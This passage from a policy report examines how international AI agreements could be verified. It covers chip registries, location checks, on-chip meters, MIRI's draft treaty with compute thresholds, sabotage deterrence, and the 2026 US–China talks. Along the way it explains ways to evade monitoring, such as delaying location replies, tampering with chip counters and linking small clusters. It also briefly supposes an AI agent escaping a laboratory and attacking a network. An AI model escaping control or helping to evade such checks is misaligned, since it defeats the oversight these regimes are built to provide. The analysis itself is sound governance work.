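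An agreement therefore needs a high enough chance of detection to deter cheating, without letting the inspecting state learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these two requirements can conflict. Suppose state B gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if caught. B does at least as well by complying when the chance of detection is at least 30/(30 + 20), or 60%. State A values the agreement at 50 and an attack on B at 30, but inspections make an attack more valuable.

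| Added value of an attack per percentage point of detection | Highest detection B can safely allow | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | No, because deterrence needs 60% |
| 0.25 | 80% | Yes, between 60% and 80% |
| 0 | 100% | Yes, from 60% upwards |

In Coe and Vaynman's model, as the last row illustrates, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. This is because, with good enough monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more surprise than one that armed openly with no agreement in place.

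Iraq is their clearest case of the conflict. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his personal security office. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 became possible after American officials devised narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without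 revealing the design of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state punishes the cheating it detects. NIPP, an American defence research institute, argues in an August 2026 paper that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If so, better detection alone wouldn't deter a government that expected its rival not to respond.

### Where AI falls

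Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why states have managed to limit some technologies and not others. Nearly all military technologies have civilian relatives, so they compare technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and therefore how many other secrets an inspector might come across. They applied the scheme to 24 technologies, including these:

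| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: best prospects | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right the "dead zone", where inspectors need to see a great deal and would learn too much from it. From 1978 the superpowers tried several times to ban anti-satellite weapons. But a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Reagan administration concluded that the necessary inspections would expose too many military and commercial secrets.

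Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. But their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors. A treaty could also limit several parts of AI development, and the two dimensions give different results for different parts.

Large training runs most resemble nuclear technology. An outsider can't tell whether a run will produce a military or a civilian model, but only a few developers carry out such runs, and inspectors could concentrate on them. If a size limit applied to every run, inspectors also wouldn't need to tell the two purposes apart. Coe and Vaynman mention that states between the world wars could similarly have banned all motor vehicles to make limits on mechanised armies easier to check. The economic cost would have been enormous. A cap on training would cost less, but it would still rule out a large model meant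 only for medicine.

Data centres are closer to warships and aircraft. A data centre is easy to recognise from its size and power supply, but it may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency at the same time. Governments would find it easier to count the chips going in than to let foreigners examine what customers run on them.

Everyday AI use falls in the dead zone because a soldier and a student may ask the same model for help with the same code, and an inspector would have to read private requests throughout the economy to tell them apart. A treaty limiting how much AI people use would therefore be much harder to verify than one limiting large training runs.

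### What each check could show

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 measures on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret programmes may be further ahead.

| Check | What it can show | What it would miss | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each registered chip | Unregistered chips and false reports | Near-term |
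| Location reports | That a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | What the chip is computing, and chips that never report | Near-term in software |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips are present, and of what type | Undeclared sites, and activity between visits | Deployable now |
| Power and satellite monitoring | Large, unexplained electricity use or heat | Small clusters, and the kind of computing | Deployable now for rough detection |
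| On-chip records | How many operations a chip has performed | Older chips and skilled tampering | Needs research and development |

A registry would assign each advanced chip an ID and track it from the factory until its owner destroys it. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023, so officials could cover new production fairly quickly. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to trace, especially smuggled ones.

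Location reports rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A cheat can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security hardware that could support such checks. Its owner could still refuse to run the software, and an inspector would need some other way to find chips that had stopped reporting.

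Inspectors can visit data centres without any new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments could jointly monitor chips entering and leaving, and rates this as highly feasible within two years. Cameras inside could show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips. Neither method would show what the chips are computing. Companies may also object, as American drug companies did in the 1990s when they lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) recounts that episode and includes trial inspections among the steps towards an international AI agency. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of worries about Chinese espionage.

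Power use and heat can reveal a large undeclared data centre but not what it is computing. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how often officials would mistake other work for AI training. Software that examines activity inside a data centre has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise.

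Even software that is right 95% of the time could produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 computing jobs break the rules and the software is equally accurate on legal and illegal jobs. It would catch 95 violations and wrongly flag 495 legal jobs, so about five of every six alarms would be false. Inspectors would have to investigate nearly 600 jobs, which would expose much lawful work.

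On-chip records could reduce this exposure most. A secure meter could report only the number of operations, much as the missile sensor reported only whether a missile was banned. The H100 already counts operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. A treaty would need a meter that resists tampering or at least shows signs of it. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four years for wide deployment. If work began at the end of 2026, such meters would come into wide use sometime between about the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

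By then the checks might control less, because chipmaking may have spread to more countries and developers may be able to train large models across distant sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Ansari estimates that governments could lose the leverage to require such devices by about 2032 in the pessimistic case, or about 2036 in the optimistic one.

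### A draft treaty with numerical limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that no one knows how to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, without a serious risk of human extinction. A draft treaty from its Technical Governance Team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing models.

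The treaty would limit the number of operations in a training run. The last two columns of the table use the same H100 speed as the earlier calculation for the 2025 rule on weights.

| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 18 days | Up to 7 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years | 7 hours to 29 days |
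| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | More than 5 years | More than 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times their proposed upper limit. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

Under the treaty, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Sixteen chips could pass the lower threshold unnoticed in under three weeks but would need about five years to reach the upper one. However, a cheat could secretly connect many clusters of this size, and a hundred of them could reach the upper threshold in 18 days if they worked together without losing speed. At the power draw given earlier for H100s, each cluster would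 need only about 20 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to pick out. The treaty therefore depends on finding the chips, and intelligence agencies would search for them using supply records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

The treaty would also restrict research, because training keeps getting more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years (ln 100/ln 3 = 4.2), and a developer could then train it without approval. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. This is intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

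Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. A state that tried to build a superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, followed by other action to disrupt the project. The treaty aims mainly at frontier capability. It would not stop companies from making more chips to run existing models, so total compute could keep growing.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree, but they expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and they suggest starting with transparency measures. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible between rivals. This offers some support for preparing early.

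They also accept that governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but argue that a company or state with sole control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom far more. This argument depends on their view that such a system is likely without a treaty. Someone who doubts that has much less reason to accept the monitoring.

Another objection is that a country could leave the treaty and quickly use the chips it still had. Scher and colleagues considered removing chips and dismantling the supply chain, which might make a violator spend a decade rebuilding, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI safely. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run at the treaty's upper limit on training compute in about seven hours. Other governments would have no time to respond to that run, though the country might need many more runs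 to build a superintelligence.

Coe and Vaynman's theory raises the problem that inspectors with permanent access to chips might learn about military systems, company secrets and the weak points of buildings that their own government might one day want to attack. Better sensors would only partly solve this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of leaks but consider it smaller than the danger from superintelligence. Two governments that shared their view might accept the inspections, but a government that thought AI was mainly a source of military strength would have good reason to refuse them.

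### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could restrain one another without an agreed limit. If one state seemed close to dominating others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might hack a training run, damage the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Expecting this, each state would hold back from seeking dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers. They doubt that a treaty to halt AI would work, because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

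Deterrence has some advantages over the draft treaty. Each state can use its own intelligence services and doesn't have to wait for international inspectors or meters on chips. A state also doesn't have to monitor laboratories with as few as 17 chips, because it is looking only for projects large enough to threaten its survival.

But a rival may not recognise such a project in time. A nuclear missile launch is obvious, whereas the decisive advance in AI might be a new training method that looks like ordinary work from outside. A government could act too late if it waited for certainty, or start a war over a commercial model if it acted on a rumour. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, keep data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. Each step would reduce the risk of a mistake, but inspection would also help an attacker plan,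 which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

The damage might also be temporary. The earlier delay formula implies that a developer that lost half its chips could recover in under nine months at the recent rate of growth, and copies of its weights might survive elsewhere. A defender of the strategy can reply that a rival could attack again, and that a developer expecting repeated attacks might decide the project isn't worth starting. This reply is weaker if developers spread their work across many protected sites. They might also build extra capacity as insurance, in which case the threat of sabotage would increase the world's total compute.

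Both proposals include disrupting dangerous projects. Scher and colleagues would do so if sanctions failed, but their coalition would have a published limit and, ideally, evidence that several governments had examined. Under deterrence, the state that carries out the attack decides for itself whether a project is dangerous. Deterrence might stop one government from seeking dominance, but it gives nobody a way to control how fast frontier AI advances, since developers could keep going as long as no rival felt threatened enough to attack.

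### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the September summit, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

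By the November meeting, the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of serious incidents, but its scope was still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Governments can accept such a channel much more easily than inspections because each decides what to reveal. It could prevent a false alarm if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese network. But it would do little to expose a secret training run, because the government responsible would not report it.

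On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called more broadly for cooperation on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control.

This promise regulates behaviour instead of possession, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone. They warn that under this approach other states can respond only after the damage is done. In this case, those states might not detect a violation even then, because an attack looks much the same from outside whether an officer or a computer gave the final order. Both governments may still keep the promise, since neither has much reason to want a machine to start a war on its own.

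As reported, neither government's account of the September or November meeting includes limits on chips, training runs, model capability or the movement of models between countries. The Straits Times reports that Bessent thought the military agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had announced its new restrictions on Chinese use of chips abroad, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

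The meetings could still make a later limit easier to negotiate. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key test would be whether officials turned the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. Regularly exchanging incident reports would help each side learn something about whether the other tells the truth, though only about incidents it can check for itself. After Shenzhen, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.
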